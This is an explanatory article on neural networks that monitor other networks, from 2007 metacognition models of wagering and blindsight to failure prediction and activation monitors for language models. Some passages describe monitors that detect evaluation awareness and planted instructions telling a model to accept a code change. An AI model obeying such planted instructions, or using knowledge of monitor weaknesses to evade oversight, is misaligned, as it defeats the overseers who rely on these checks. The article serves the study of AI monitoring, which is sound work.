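# Neural networks that monitor other neural networks, and whether they could let AI systems monitor themselves

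## What it means for one network to monitor another

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Training on examples, rather than a programmer's rules, sets how strongly each unit affects the next. Along the way, the network computes many numbers that users never see. A monitor is a second network, or a much smaller trained classifier, that takes those hidden numbers as input and judges, for instance, whether the first network's answer is right or what it is about to do. The first network, which does the task, is called the monitored network. Cognitive scientists built small pairs of this kind in 2007 to model human awareness. AI researchers now build monitors for large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, because a model's text may not reveal errors or misconduct. Whether a network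 could monitor itself is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as "itself".

### Layers, activations and output

Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, used a small network that recognises the digits on a digital watch. It has seven input units, one for each bar of the display, set to 1 if the bar is lit and 0 if it is dark. These feed 100 hidden units, which feed 10 output units, one per digit.

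Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one unit has a weight of 2 on the middle bar, −1 on the top bar and 0 on the rest. The digit 4 lights the middle bar but not the top one, so the sum is 2 and the unit's value, on the usual squeezing function, is 0.88. The digit 0 lights the top bar but not the middle one, which gives a sum of −1 and a value of 0.27. These values are the unit's activations, and the values of all 100 hidden units for a digit are the hidden layer's activations for that digit. The output units do the same calculation with those 100 numbers, and the largest of the ten results is the network's answer. A large language model has dozens of layers and thousands of activations per layer for every fragment of text, and it outputs a score for each fragment that might come next.

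This procedure doesn't estimate how good the answer is. During training, a program compares the output with the right digit and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, but that comparison happens outside the network and stops when training ends. After that, the network outputs ten numbers whether it reads an 8 correctly or misreads it.

Cleeremans and colleagues make the point with an older network, which Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986 to complete family relationships. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, it should answer "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or English. Some hidden units still came to track nationality, but the network could not use the fact that it drew this distinction. The philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described such knowledge as "in the network" rather than "for the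 network". *Higher order thoughts in action* (Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues, 2012) puts a thermostat and a Venus flytrap in the same class, because both are sensitive to something but have no machinery for registering that they are.

The digit network's numbers often contain evidence about its reliability. The gap between the highest and second-highest outputs tends to be small where mistakes are common, and an unusual input may produce a pattern of hidden-unit activity unlike any produced in training. The network lacks a part that turns such evidence into an assessment, and a monitor is an attempt to add one.

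### Monitoring and control

The terms for describing a monitor and what it monitors come from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided mental processes into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level but is not modeled by it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which changes the task process or its state so that an action starts, continues or stops. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

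A student preparing for an examination is monitoring when she judges how well she has learned an item, and exercising control when she then decides whether to keep studying it or move on. In an experiment by Nelson and R. Jacob Leonesio, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. They later recalled 49 per cent of the items, so their judgements about when to stop were often wrong.

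Control alone returns no information about the task, so it is useful only with monitoring. Monitoring can exist without control, and Nelson and Narens compare this case to a spy, who has information about a system but no power over it. Many monitors of AI systems work this way, outputting a score and leaving a person or another program to decide what to do with it.

Metacognition, or cognition about cognition, includes both monitoring and control, and a computer system can have it without reading activations. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021) proposed a system in which a fast solver offers a solution together with a confidence level. A supervising module weighs that confidence against records of past performance, the expected reward and the time available, then either accepts the solution or calls a slower solver. The module does not read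 the solver's internal activity and relies partly on the solver's own report of its confidence, whereas a monitor of activations does not depend on such a report.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had sketched a more intrusive design in *B-Brains*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He suggested dividing a brain into an A-brain, connected to the outside world, and a B-brain, connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain could learn to detect when the A-brain was repeating itself and stop it, or when it was lost in detail and shift it to a broader view. It would not need to understand what the A-brain's activity meant, just as a management consultant can assess a client's methods without mastering the client's trade. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, explains that this might work because any method that involves search can loop or meander, so a detector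 for these problems need not understand the method. Minsky also saw that a B-brain might mistake the adding of a long column of figures for a pointless loop and interrupt it, and that two parts that watched each other too closely might make the whole system unstable.

### Three ways to connect a monitor

The B-brain both reads and adjusts the network it monitors. The monitors that researchers have built vary in how much they read and adjust, depending largely on how they are connected to the other network.

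**A separate monitor** is a second network that receives a copy of the monitored network's activations without changing how that network runs. In one simulation by Cleeremans and colleagues, the monitor received the activations of the five hidden units in a network that identified digits, and learned to reproduce the values of all 35 of that network's units (20 input, 5 hidden and 10 output). In another, the monitor output a high or low wager on whether the digit was right. Only the researchers received these outputs. Timmermans and colleagues say one of the limitations of such models is that nothing the second network learns can affect the first.

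A recent counterpart for language models is the activation oracle, a copy of a model that researchers train to answer their questions about the original's activations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers extracted an activation at a quarter, half or three quarters of the model's depth, gave it to the oracle, and asked whether the model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. They put the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last, and compared the scores it gave the two words.

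Starting from a copy has a practical advantage. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model already computes in its own system of representations, while a different model must first learn to translate. The paper attributes this advantage to architecture and does not treat it as evidence of introspection. The wiring supports this reading, at least for the oracle just described, because the original model never receives the oracle's answers.

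**An attached monitor** reuses the monitored network. Researchers freeze the network's weights and train only a small addition. The simplest kind is a probe, a classifier that may do no more than take a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and convert it into a probability. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, used something larger, a LoRA adapter, which adds a correction to the frozen weights at many points in the network:

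h′ = (W + m · (α/R) · BA) h

Here h is the list of numbers that arrives at some point in the network, h′ is the list that leaves that point, and W is the frozen weights. Training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, which share the width R, and α is a fixed scale. If h and h′ each hold 5,000 numbers and R = 16, W has 25 million entries, while B and A together have 160,000. The switch m is 0 during the conversation with the user and becomes 1 at a special marker afterward. Until then the equation reduces to h′ = Wh, and the model behaves exactly as it would with no monitor.

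This monitor takes in everything the frozen model has stored from the conversation, plus a question about it, such as whether a hint changed the model's answer. It outputs a probability of "Yes", which goes to whoever oversees the model. The model has already answered by then, so the result cannot alter that answer unless an engineer builds a way to feed it back to the model.

**A built-in monitor** is part of the network it reads and sends its output back to that network. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* (2022) describes a network in which one part stores an input pattern. When it is time to choose, that part emits a value that depends on whether the memory is still there. The value makes a single modulatory neuron positive or negative, and this neuron changes how some of the network's connections adapt.

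Ordinary language models have some of the connections they would need to monitor themselves. Their higher layers take in what lower layers have computed, and the processing of each new word can draw on stored activations from earlier ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model uses these connections to assess itself. One test is to plant a known concept in the activations and ask the model whether it detects anything.

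Only the built-in arrangement is fully self-monitoring. An attached monitor is a borderline case because it shares most of its weights with the monitored network, but its output normally leaves the system.

### What a monitor may predict

A monitor can try to determine whether a network's answer is correct, what kind of content the network is processing, or what the network will do. One task devised by Oldfield and colleagues shows how much these targets can differ. A model retrieves a proposed code change and decides whether to accept it. In half of the paired runs, the researchers plant an instruction to accept in the retrieved material. One monitor might predict whether the model's verdict on the code is right, another whether the retrieved material contains a planted instruction, and a third whether the model will obey it. The model can process the instruction but ignore it, or obey it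 and still be right if the code happens to be good.

Each target needs its own kind of training label. Labelling correctness requires an answer key, while labelling content requires only knowing the network's input. Labelling behaviour requires observing what the model does, and a single run can't show why it did it. Oldfield and colleagues therefore ran each case twice, with and without the planted text. They labelled a case positive if the model gave the answer the text was meant to produce when the text was present, but not when it was absent. They also trained monitors to predict whether a model would change its answer if it saw a hint, using only runs without one.

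Research on people makes a similar distinction between content and correctness. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, report that ratings of how visible a stimulus was and ratings of confidence in the decision usually rise and fall together, but that careful analysis can separate them. They also warn that a confidence judgement can rest on the stimulus rather than on a representation of the decision, which applies to any monitor of correctness. A monitor of the digit network, for example, might learn only that half-lit displays tend to lead to errors. It would then predict errors quite well using only information that an observer of the display could also see.

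### How to score a monitor

Suppose that a network has answered ten questions, and that for each one a monitor outputs a probability that the answer is wrong. Four answers are in fact wrong. The cases, in order of the monitor's output, are these:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 95% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 45% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
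| Answer | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |

To act on these numbers, someone has to choose a threshold. If the monitor flags every case above 60%, it flags cases 1 to 4. It catches three of the four wrong answers and wrongly flags one of the six right ones, a false-alarm rate of about 17%. A threshold of 30% catches all four errors, but it also flags three right answers, cases 3, 5 and 6, which raises the false-alarm rate to 50%. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when the monitor is looking for something rare. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 10,000 mistaken flags.

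AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks cases, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a wrong answer, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. Cases 1 and 2 each score higher than all six right answers, case 4 scores higher than five, and case 7 higher than three. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In Oldfield and colleagues' experiments, language models without monitor training scored between 0.64 and 0.80 on such questions about their own behaviour, and the trained adapters scored between 0.96 and 0.98.

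Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is how closely the monitor's probabilities match the actual frequency of wrong answers. Over cases 1 to 5 the monitor's average probability of error is 75%, but only three of the five answers (60%) are wrong. Over cases 6 to 10 the average is 25%, and one answer in five (20%) is wrong. The monitor therefore overstates the risk in both halves. Multiplying every probability by 0.8 would make both averages match the error rates, and the AUROC would remain 0.83 because the order of the cases would not change. In practice, choosing such a factor takes far more than ten answers already known to be right or wrong, and a factor that fits one kind of question may not fit another.

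## A second network that bets on the first one's decisions

Cleeremans and colleagues based the idea of a monitor that bets on an experiment with people. In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey asked participants to make a decision and then bet a large or small sum that it was right, a procedure called post-decision wagering. They reasoned that people who want to win money will bet high when they know what their decision is based on and low when they are unsure. Someone who decides well but bets badly would then be using knowledge without being aware of it. One participant, the patient GY, has blindsight, so he can locate stimuli in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. When the stimuli were faint, he still located most of them correctly, but he bet low on most of his correct answers.

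Cleeremans and colleagues connected the digit network's 100 hidden units to a second network with 100 hidden units and one output unit for each wager. The second network's wagers got worse over the first 40 of 200 rounds of training. At the start, the digit network misread most digits, so the second network did well by betting low nearly every time. This worked less well as the digit network improved, and around the 40th round, when it was right about half the time, the wagers were no better than chance. Later, the wagers improved again because the digit network read most digits correctly and the second network mostly bet high.

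That midpoint is the most informative stage of the experiment because it is the only one where betting the same way every time gains nothing. A monitor that could tell good readings from bad ones would have beaten chance there. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that the second network then stopped using its safe strategy and began to search the hidden units for a way to tell good readings from bad. It may have done so, but its later success could also have come from betting high more often as the digit network improved.

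### Comparing input with output

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, kept the two wagering units but changed their input. In two of their three simulations, the first network is an autoassociator, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The input passes through a layer of hidden units, so a familiar pattern should come out nearly intact, while a noisy or unfamiliar one comes out distorted. In the simplest case, the most active output unit is the network's answer.

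A comparator with fixed connections then subtracts the output from the input, unit by unit. Each of the two wagering units takes a weighted sum of the differences, and the more active unit decides the bet. Training adjusts only these weights, so that right answers lead to high wagers and wrong answers to low ones.

Suppose that a light can appear at one of three positions and that it appears at position 2, once clearly and once in heavy noise. These numbers are invented for illustration:

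| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear light: input | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clear light: output | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Noisy light: input | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Noisy light: output | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Difference | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The first network correctly outputs "position 2" for the clear light but incorrectly outputs "position 1" for the noisy one. In this example, the low-wager unit adds up the three differences, and the high-wager unit subtracts that total from 0.3. For the clear light the total is 0, so the high unit's value of 0.3 exceeds the low unit's 0, and the second network bets high. For the noisy light the total is 0.5, so the low unit's value of 0.5 exceeds the high unit's −0.2, and the second network bets low.

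In this example, differences of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 would have cancelled out and produced a high wager on a badly distorted pattern. Training can find better weights, but an excess and a shortfall at the same position will always push a weighted sum in opposite directions, although either can be a sign of error.

Pasquali and colleagues designed the comparator to meet two requirements. The monitor had to reach the first network's knowledge by a route other than the one that produces its answers, and it had to represent how accurate that knowledge was as well as what it was about. The comparator does not read the hidden units directly, but Timmermans and colleagues describe it as reading them indirectly, since the output is computed from them. Anyone with the input and the full set of output numbers could do the same subtraction, so good wagers from this design are not evidence that the hidden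 units contain anything more.

### Three simulations

In the blindsight simulation, 15 pairs of networks learned to locate a stimulus and to bet on the location at the same time. The researchers then tested them on the patterns they had learned and on noisier versions that represented stimuli below GY's threshold. They added noise instead of cutting the connection between the two networks because a cut would obviously separate betting from performance. With weak stimuli, the first networks were right on 78.5% of trials, but only 48.5% of wagers were advantageous, meaning high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. With strong stimuli, the figures were 80% and 66%. Betting improved while performance hardly changed, the kind of dissociation that Persaud and colleagues had reported in GY.

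These monitors were tested on the same patterns they had learned to bet on. The second simulation tested whether betting could carry over to new material. It copied an experiment in which people memorise strings of letters, such as TSXVPP, without knowing that the strings are generated by a set of rules called an artificial grammar. They can later tell new strings that follow the rules from ones that don't at a rate better than chance, but they bet poorly on their answers until someone explains the rules.

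Before training the networks on letter strings, the researchers trained them on random patterns. The first network learned from only half of these patterns, so the second network received both good and bad reproductions. It learned to bet high when the first network's output matched its input and low when it did not. The researchers then reset the first network to its starting weights, froze the second, and trained the first on grammatical strings. After short training, the first network classified 71.8% of strings correctly, and 56% of wagers were advantageous. After long training, which simulated being told the rules, it classified 98% correctly, and 65% of wagers were advantageous.

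The frozen second network therefore had some success with material it had never trained on. The comparator makes this possible, because a large difference between input and output means a poor reproduction whether the pattern is random or made of letters. Researchers who train correctness predictors for today's language models also have to test whether a predictor works on questions it wasn't trained on.

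The third simulation modelled the Iowa Gambling task, in which a player picks cards from four decks, some of which offer large wins but lose money in the long run. In the version by Persaud and colleagues, the player also bets on each card before turning it over. People usually improve their choice of deck well before they improve their bets, but the bets lag less when an experimenter asks specific questions about what each deck pays. The simulation could not use a comparator because the input doesn't show which deck will win, so there is no correct pattern to subtract from. Pasquali and colleagues instead returned to the 2007 arrangement, connecting the second network directly to the first one's hidden units. Both networks learned together from wins and losses. The second network's bets lagged behind the choice of deck when its learning rate was low and followed closely when the rate was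 high. This resembles the human results, although a slow learner would lag whether or not awareness was involved.

Pasquali and colleagues say that this monitor lacks independence from the first network. Its own hidden units learn to interpret the first network's hidden units from the outcomes of this one game, so what it learns could not transfer as the comparator's wagering did. They also argue that it never represents accuracy as such, so its knowledge stays "in" the system without being available "for" it. This second claim is harder to accept, because a monitor that bets well on wins must carry some information about how likely the choice is to succeed. In 2007 the same researchers had described a monitor with the same wiring as "wholly independent" of the first network's processing. By 2010 they also required the monitor's inputs to have a meaning that did not depend on the task.

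### Caution or insight?

We can use the published tables to check whether the monitors could tell right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns below are calculated from those tables, and the figures for networks are averages over 15 networks. The last row uses values that Pasquali and colleagues extrapolated from a figure in the original study.

| | Right answers | Advantageous wagers | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers |
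|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, weak stimuli | 78.5% | 48.5% | 37% | 9% |
| Networks, strong stimuli | 80% | 66% | 63% | 22.5% |
| GY, weak stimuli | 74% | 32% | 16% | 23% |
| GY, strong stimuli | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Networks, grammar, short training | 72% | 56% | 51% | 30% |
| Networks, grammar, long training | 98% | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| People, grammar, rules unknown | 80.5% | 49% | 45% | 33% |
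| People, grammar, rules known | 73% | 73% | 73% | 27% |

A monitor that always bet high would make an advantageous wager on every right answer. It would have scored 78.5% with weak stimuli and 80% with strong ones, while the trained monitors scored 48.5% and 66%. The same rule would have matched or beaten the bets in every row of the table, including the people's. Because this rule involves no monitoring, the share of advantageous wagers is a poor measure of how much a monitor can detect.

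The networks' bets on weak-stimulus trials contained information about errors, although Pasquali and colleagues treated the 48.5% rate of advantageous bets as chance because it is close to half. The networks bet high on only 31% of these trials, and if they had picked that 31% at random, only about 39% of their bets would have been advantageous. The last two columns also show that the networks bet high four times as often after right answers as after wrong ones.

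Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates this kind of discrimination from general willingness to bet. If H is the share of right answers that get a high bet and F is the share of wrong answers that do, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher criterion means more cautious betting. For the networks, sensitivity was about 0.99 with weak stimuli and 1.09 with strong ones, while the criterion fell from 0.83 to 0.21. Most of the difference between the two conditions was therefore caution. The monitors detected errors almost as well in noise, but they bet high less often.

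GY's sensitivity, by contrast, fell from about 1.68 with strong stimuli to about −0.25 with weak ones, where he bet high slightly more often when he was wrong than when he was right. On these figures, he lost nearly all ability to tell his correct answers from his errors, so the simulation reproduced the fall in good bets for a different reason. Timmermans and colleagues repeated the simulation, applied signal detection theory to it, and also found that sensitivity survived the noise while the criterion became very conservative. They acknowledge the mismatch with the patient data, but point to work by Overgaard and colleagues in which blindsight looked more like caution when patients could use a graded scale instead of two bets.

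Caution can also change for reasons unrelated to awareness. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, had 13 people judge whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word, then bet on their judgement. The low bet was always 50 pence, while the high bet varied between blocks from £1 to £10. As the high bet grew, people chose it less often after right answers, although they recognised words just as well. A model that gave losses more weight than equal gains fitted these choices much better than one that weighted both equally. On average, it gave losses 2.74 times the weight of gains.

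Larger stakes mainly changed the criterion, as that model predicts. The exception was the hardest stimuli, for which sensitivity fell from 0.91 with £1 bets to 0.50 with £10 bets, so the stakes also seemed to make people worse at recognising their own errors. Fleming and Dolan conclude that wagers do not measure awareness directly. They also report that GY bet high after 48% of correct answers in his blind field, whereas Pasquali and colleagues' table implies 16%. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure for him.

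Training gave the networks a betting criterion, even though they had no money at stake. A developer could shift this criterion by changing the mix of right and wrong answers in training, or the penalty for each kind of bad bet. Such a change could raise the share of advantageous wagers without the monitor detecting any more errors.

### One signal or two

Pasquali and colleagues rejected the simplest signal detection model as an account of their comparator networks. In these, the second network has to learn to make a separate classification, based on the pattern of differences between input and output. In the signal detection model, confidence comes from the evidence that produced the decision, so a system that answers "word" bets high if the evidence for "word" was strong and low if it was weak.

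That pattern can hold details that a single error score loses. An error of 0.4 gives a squared error of 0.16 whether it occurs at position 1 or position 2, but it appears at a different place in the comparator. Timmermans and colleagues use this to interpret a finding by Scott and colleagues, whose participants could not tell grammatical from ungrammatical strings better than chance but were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A confidence judgement that only reread the decision signal could not have distinguished the two. However, Maniscalco and Lau compared several signal detection models and found that people's ratings fitted best if confidence came from a noisy copy of the evidence behind the decision, with no parallel channel.

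Fleming and Daw's *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017) puts both positions into one mathematical framework. In an example task, a person judges whether dots on a screen move right (d = 1) or left (d = −1). The evidence for the decision, X_act, is a noisy sample centred on d, and the answer a is "right" if X_act is above zero. Confidence is the probability that a equals d. The paper compares three models that differ in the evidence used to calculate this probability.

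**The first-order model** computes confidence from X_act, the same evidence that determines the answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and X_act is 0.5, the answer is "right" and the probability that it is correct is 73%. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because evidence that favoured "left" would have changed the answer. The model therefore cannot explain how people notice an error as soon as they make it.

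In the postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the answer. Suppose the new sample is −1.5. Added to the first sample, it gives a total of −1, and confidence in "right" drops to 12%, so the system has detected a probable error. Confidence still uses all the evidence behind the decision, plus the evidence that arrived afterward.

**In the second-order model**, confidence has a sample of its own, X_conf, which may be more or less noisy than X_act and may be only loosely correlated with it. The part of the system that rates confidence has no direct access to X_act. It has to infer how reliable the decision was, much as one person judges another's answer, and the answer itself is part of the evidence:

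P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

If the two samples are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1, X_conf is −1, and the answer was "right", then X_conf alone gives odds of 0.135 to 1 that the dots moved right, or a confidence of 12%. But a decision-maker with this much noise answers "right" on 84% of rightward trials and 16% of leftward ones, so taking the answer into account multiplies the odds by 5.3. This raises them to 0.72 to 1, or a confidence of 42%, so an error is still more likely than not.

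Because this model uses the answer, it predicts, unlike the simpler models, that people will be better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones when they rate their confidence after answering than before. Fleming and Daw found support for this in another group's anagram experiment, which they came across after making the prediction. Ratings made after the decision were also lower overall, as the model predicts, but that difference was not statistically significant. Other familiar findings don't help to choose between the models. For example, all three reproduce the way confidence rises with stimulus strength on correct trials and falls with it on errors.

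The simpler models are special cases of the second-order model. If the two samples are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the second-order model becomes the first-order one. If they are highly correlated and X_conf is noisier, confidence looks like a degraded copy of the decision signal, as Maniscalco and Lau found. If the correlation is low, confidence seems to have its own channel, and it can track errors even when decisions are close to random, as in the grammar experiment by Scott and colleagues. The dispute over one route or two then becomes a question of how closely the two samples are related, which may vary from task to task. Fleming and Daw don't claim that people always compute confidence in the second-order way.

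In Fleming and Daw's simulations, the share of detected errors was highest when the confidence sample had little noise, and it fell as that sample became more closely tied to the decision. A monitor that received exactly the same evidence that produced an answer could rank answers by confidence, but it could never conclude that one was probably wrong. To do that, it would need additional evidence or a better way of using the same evidence.

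The framework doesn't explain how a system would learn the noise levels and the correlation that the calculation requires. Fleming and Daw show that wrong beliefs about these values lead to systematic overconfidence or underconfidence, even when the evidence is unchanged. Timmermans and colleagues had objected in 2012 that signal detection models describe a criterion without explaining how the brain acquires one. Their networks learn one through training, but they produce each answer in a single step, so they cannot show confidence developing over time.

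### Higher-order theories of consciousness

The researchers behind these networks were more interested in consciousness than in catching errors. The philosopher David Rosenthal developed higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the system that has it also represents itself as being in that state. In an example from *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the perception of a red apple becomes conscious through a second representation of oneself as seeing the apple. A network that represents another network's states looks like a simple version of this arrangement.

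An old objection applies to both the theory and the networks. Either the second representation needs a third to make it conscious, and so on without end, or an unconscious state somehow makes another state conscious. Cleeremans and colleagues accept the second option and reply that higher-order representations differ from others in their function, which is to inform an agent about its own states. This explains why such representations would be useful, but it doesn't settle the objection because it may not explain why there should be any experience.

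Higher-order theories also differ on what the second representation must contain. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) distinguishes three versions. In higher-order state space theory, a monitoring mechanism assesses how strong a first-order representation is, and the representation's content becomes conscious if the assessment passes a threshold. Perceptual reality monitoring theory adds a judgement about whether the signal came from the world or from the imagination, and treats hallucination as a failure of that judgement. A third theory, called "higher-order representation of a representation", requires the content itself to appear again at the higher level. A unit that outputs a high or low wager partly resembles the first version, which needs only one dimension, but it cannot represent the content that the third requires.

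Cleeremans and colleagues' "radical plasticity thesis" sets further conditions: a system is conscious only if it has learned for itself about its own representations and cares about what happens to it. They said no artificial system of the time could do this. Pasquali and colleagues do not claim that their networks are conscious "in any sense", or that the mechanism is sufficient or even necessary for awareness. They offer it as a basic principle of metacognition and assume, without testing it, that such representations would also allow top-down control of the first network.

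The case for that restraint has grown stronger as confidence estimates have become more common in AI. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) points out that many artificial networks now estimate how likely their outputs are to be right, yet show no plausible sign of the experience that higher-order theories try to explain. The paper adds that people's brains also produce signals of error and uncertainty that people are not aware of. A defender of the theory could answer that a confidence score is the wrong kind of higher-order representation, but would then have to specify the right kind.

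One possible requirement is that the representation should guide behaviour. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) interprets higher-order theories this way, and describes its own test of artificial agents as partial. In that test, it was possible to decode from an agent's activity whether its input had been corrupted, including by kinds of corruption absent from training. The paper notes that this doesn't show that the agent represents the corruption separately from its ordinary encoding of the input. In the wagering networks, by contrast, the second network is clearly separate, but its bets don't affect what the first one does.

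*Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that would have both properties. Second networks would each read the activations of one layer in a perceptual network and output the probability that the layer represents the world correctly. The rest of the system would receive these probabilities as tags, which it could use when deciding what to believe or do. The second networks could learn directly from the truth where it is available, for instance when touch or movement can check what the system sees. Where it isn't, they could predict the next activations from earlier ones and assign a lower probability when the prediction error is large. Like the comparator, this method turns a mismatch into a judgement of reliability, but the mismatch is between expected and actual activations inside the network. The design is only a sketch, and no experiment has yet shown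 that the tags would be accurate.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) reports an experiment on agents with a "self-model", a component that compresses the contents of a shared workspace into two dimensions and supplies the signal for confidence. When the researchers removed this component, accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but confidence became constant and its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell to chance. They compare the result to blindsight. But any constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, so the experiment confirms that the agents' confidence depended entirely on this component. Pasquali and colleagues had declined to use a similar manipulation in 2010 because they thought its outcome was obvious.

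## Networks that predict when another network is wrong

Engineers have trained networks on the same label as the wagering networks, whether the monitored network answered correctly, to catch mistakes in working systems. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) calls this task failure prediction and defines it as predicting, at run time, whether a trained model has made the right decision on a given input. A self-driving car with such a monitor could slow down when its vision network was probably wrong.

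Most classifiers already output a number that looks like confidence. They turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, but that probability is often close to 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, tested this measure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A threshold that accepted 95% of the network's right answers also accepted 47.5% of its wrong ones.

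### Rebuilding the input

An early solution judged a network's reliability by how well it could rebuild its input, instead of by its output probabilities. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), Pomerleau trained a network to steer a test vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. The network had far fewer hidden units than pixels, so the hidden units could encode only features that recurred in training, such as the position of the road's edges. Pomerleau added one output unit per pixel and trained the network to both steer and rebuild the image from the same hidden units. On an unfamiliar road, the rebuilt image matched the original poorly, which suggested that the steering would be poor too.

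Pomerleau measured the match between the image I and the rebuilt image R by their correlation:

ρ(I, R) = [mean(I × R) − mean(I) × mean(R)] / (σ_I × σ_R)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values, and the reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A rebuilt version at half the brightness (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) has a correlation of 1 and therefore no error. A version with the original values in a different order (0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 0.6) has a correlation of 0.6 and an error of 0.4. The comparator that Pasquali and colleagues later used subtracts values unit by unit, so it would have detected a difference in both cases.

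Reconstruction error and steering error had a correlation of 0.92 over a quarter of a mile where a one-lane path became a two-lane street. Part of this correlation probably comes from the single change of road, since any signal that rose at that point would also have followed the steering error. Reconstruction error was still useful for controlling the vehicle, which drove faster when the error was low. By running several networks side by side and letting the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer, the vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

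This method detects unfamiliar inputs but isn't trained on the network's mistakes, so it would miss a wrong response to a familiar scene. Pomerleau attributes its success to the network's few hidden units and narrow range of training, so a larger network might accurately reconstruct an image of a road without being able to steer on it.

### Monitors that learn from mistakes

A more direct method is to run a network on labelled examples, record where it fails, and train a monitor to predict those failures. *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (Chen, Navrátil and colleagues, 2018) calls such a monitor a meta-model and compares two kinds. A black-box meta-model receives only the monitored network's final probabilities, while a white-box meta-model also receives information from the network's inner layers.

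The white-box meta-model used probes attached to 17 layers of an image classifier, each trained to name the object in a picture from that layer's activations alone. It took the ten probabilities from every probe and output the probability that the classifier's answer was right. For example, if the probes on late layers favoured "deer" but the final output was "horse", the disagreement could be a sign of error. The classifier was trained on 30,000 photographs and the meta-model on 10,000 different ones. Using different photographs matters because a network makes few mistakes on its own training examples, which leaves a monitor little to learn from.

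With accurate training labels, the best white-box meta-model did no better than the classifier's highest probability; both had an AUROC of 0.91. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones, as might happen if casual online workers labeled the pictures. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 77.4%, and the AUROC of its highest probability fell to 0.74. The best black-box meta-model reached 0.80, and the best white-box one reached 0.88.

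The white-box meta-model relied mostly on the last layer when the labels were accurate. With noisy labels, it almost ignored that layer and used earlier layers instead. Chen and colleagues think the wrong labels had affected those earlier layers less.

### The probability of the true class

Corbière and colleagues instead trained the monitor to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, which may not be the class it chose. The invented example below shows a three-class network's outputs for four pictures of cats.

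| Picture | Cat | Dog | Fox | Answer | Highest probability | True-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 4% | cat (right) | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 40% | 35% | 25% | cat (right) | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 15% | 80% | 5% | dog (wrong) | 80% | 15% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% | 8% | dog (wrong) | 50% | 42% |

Ranking the pictures by their highest probability puts the right answer above the wrong one in two of the four pairs, which is no better than guessing, because picture 2 ranks below both errors. Ranking them by true-class probability puts the right answer higher in three of the four. The improvement comes from picture 3, a confident error with a high probability for "dog" but a low one for "cat".

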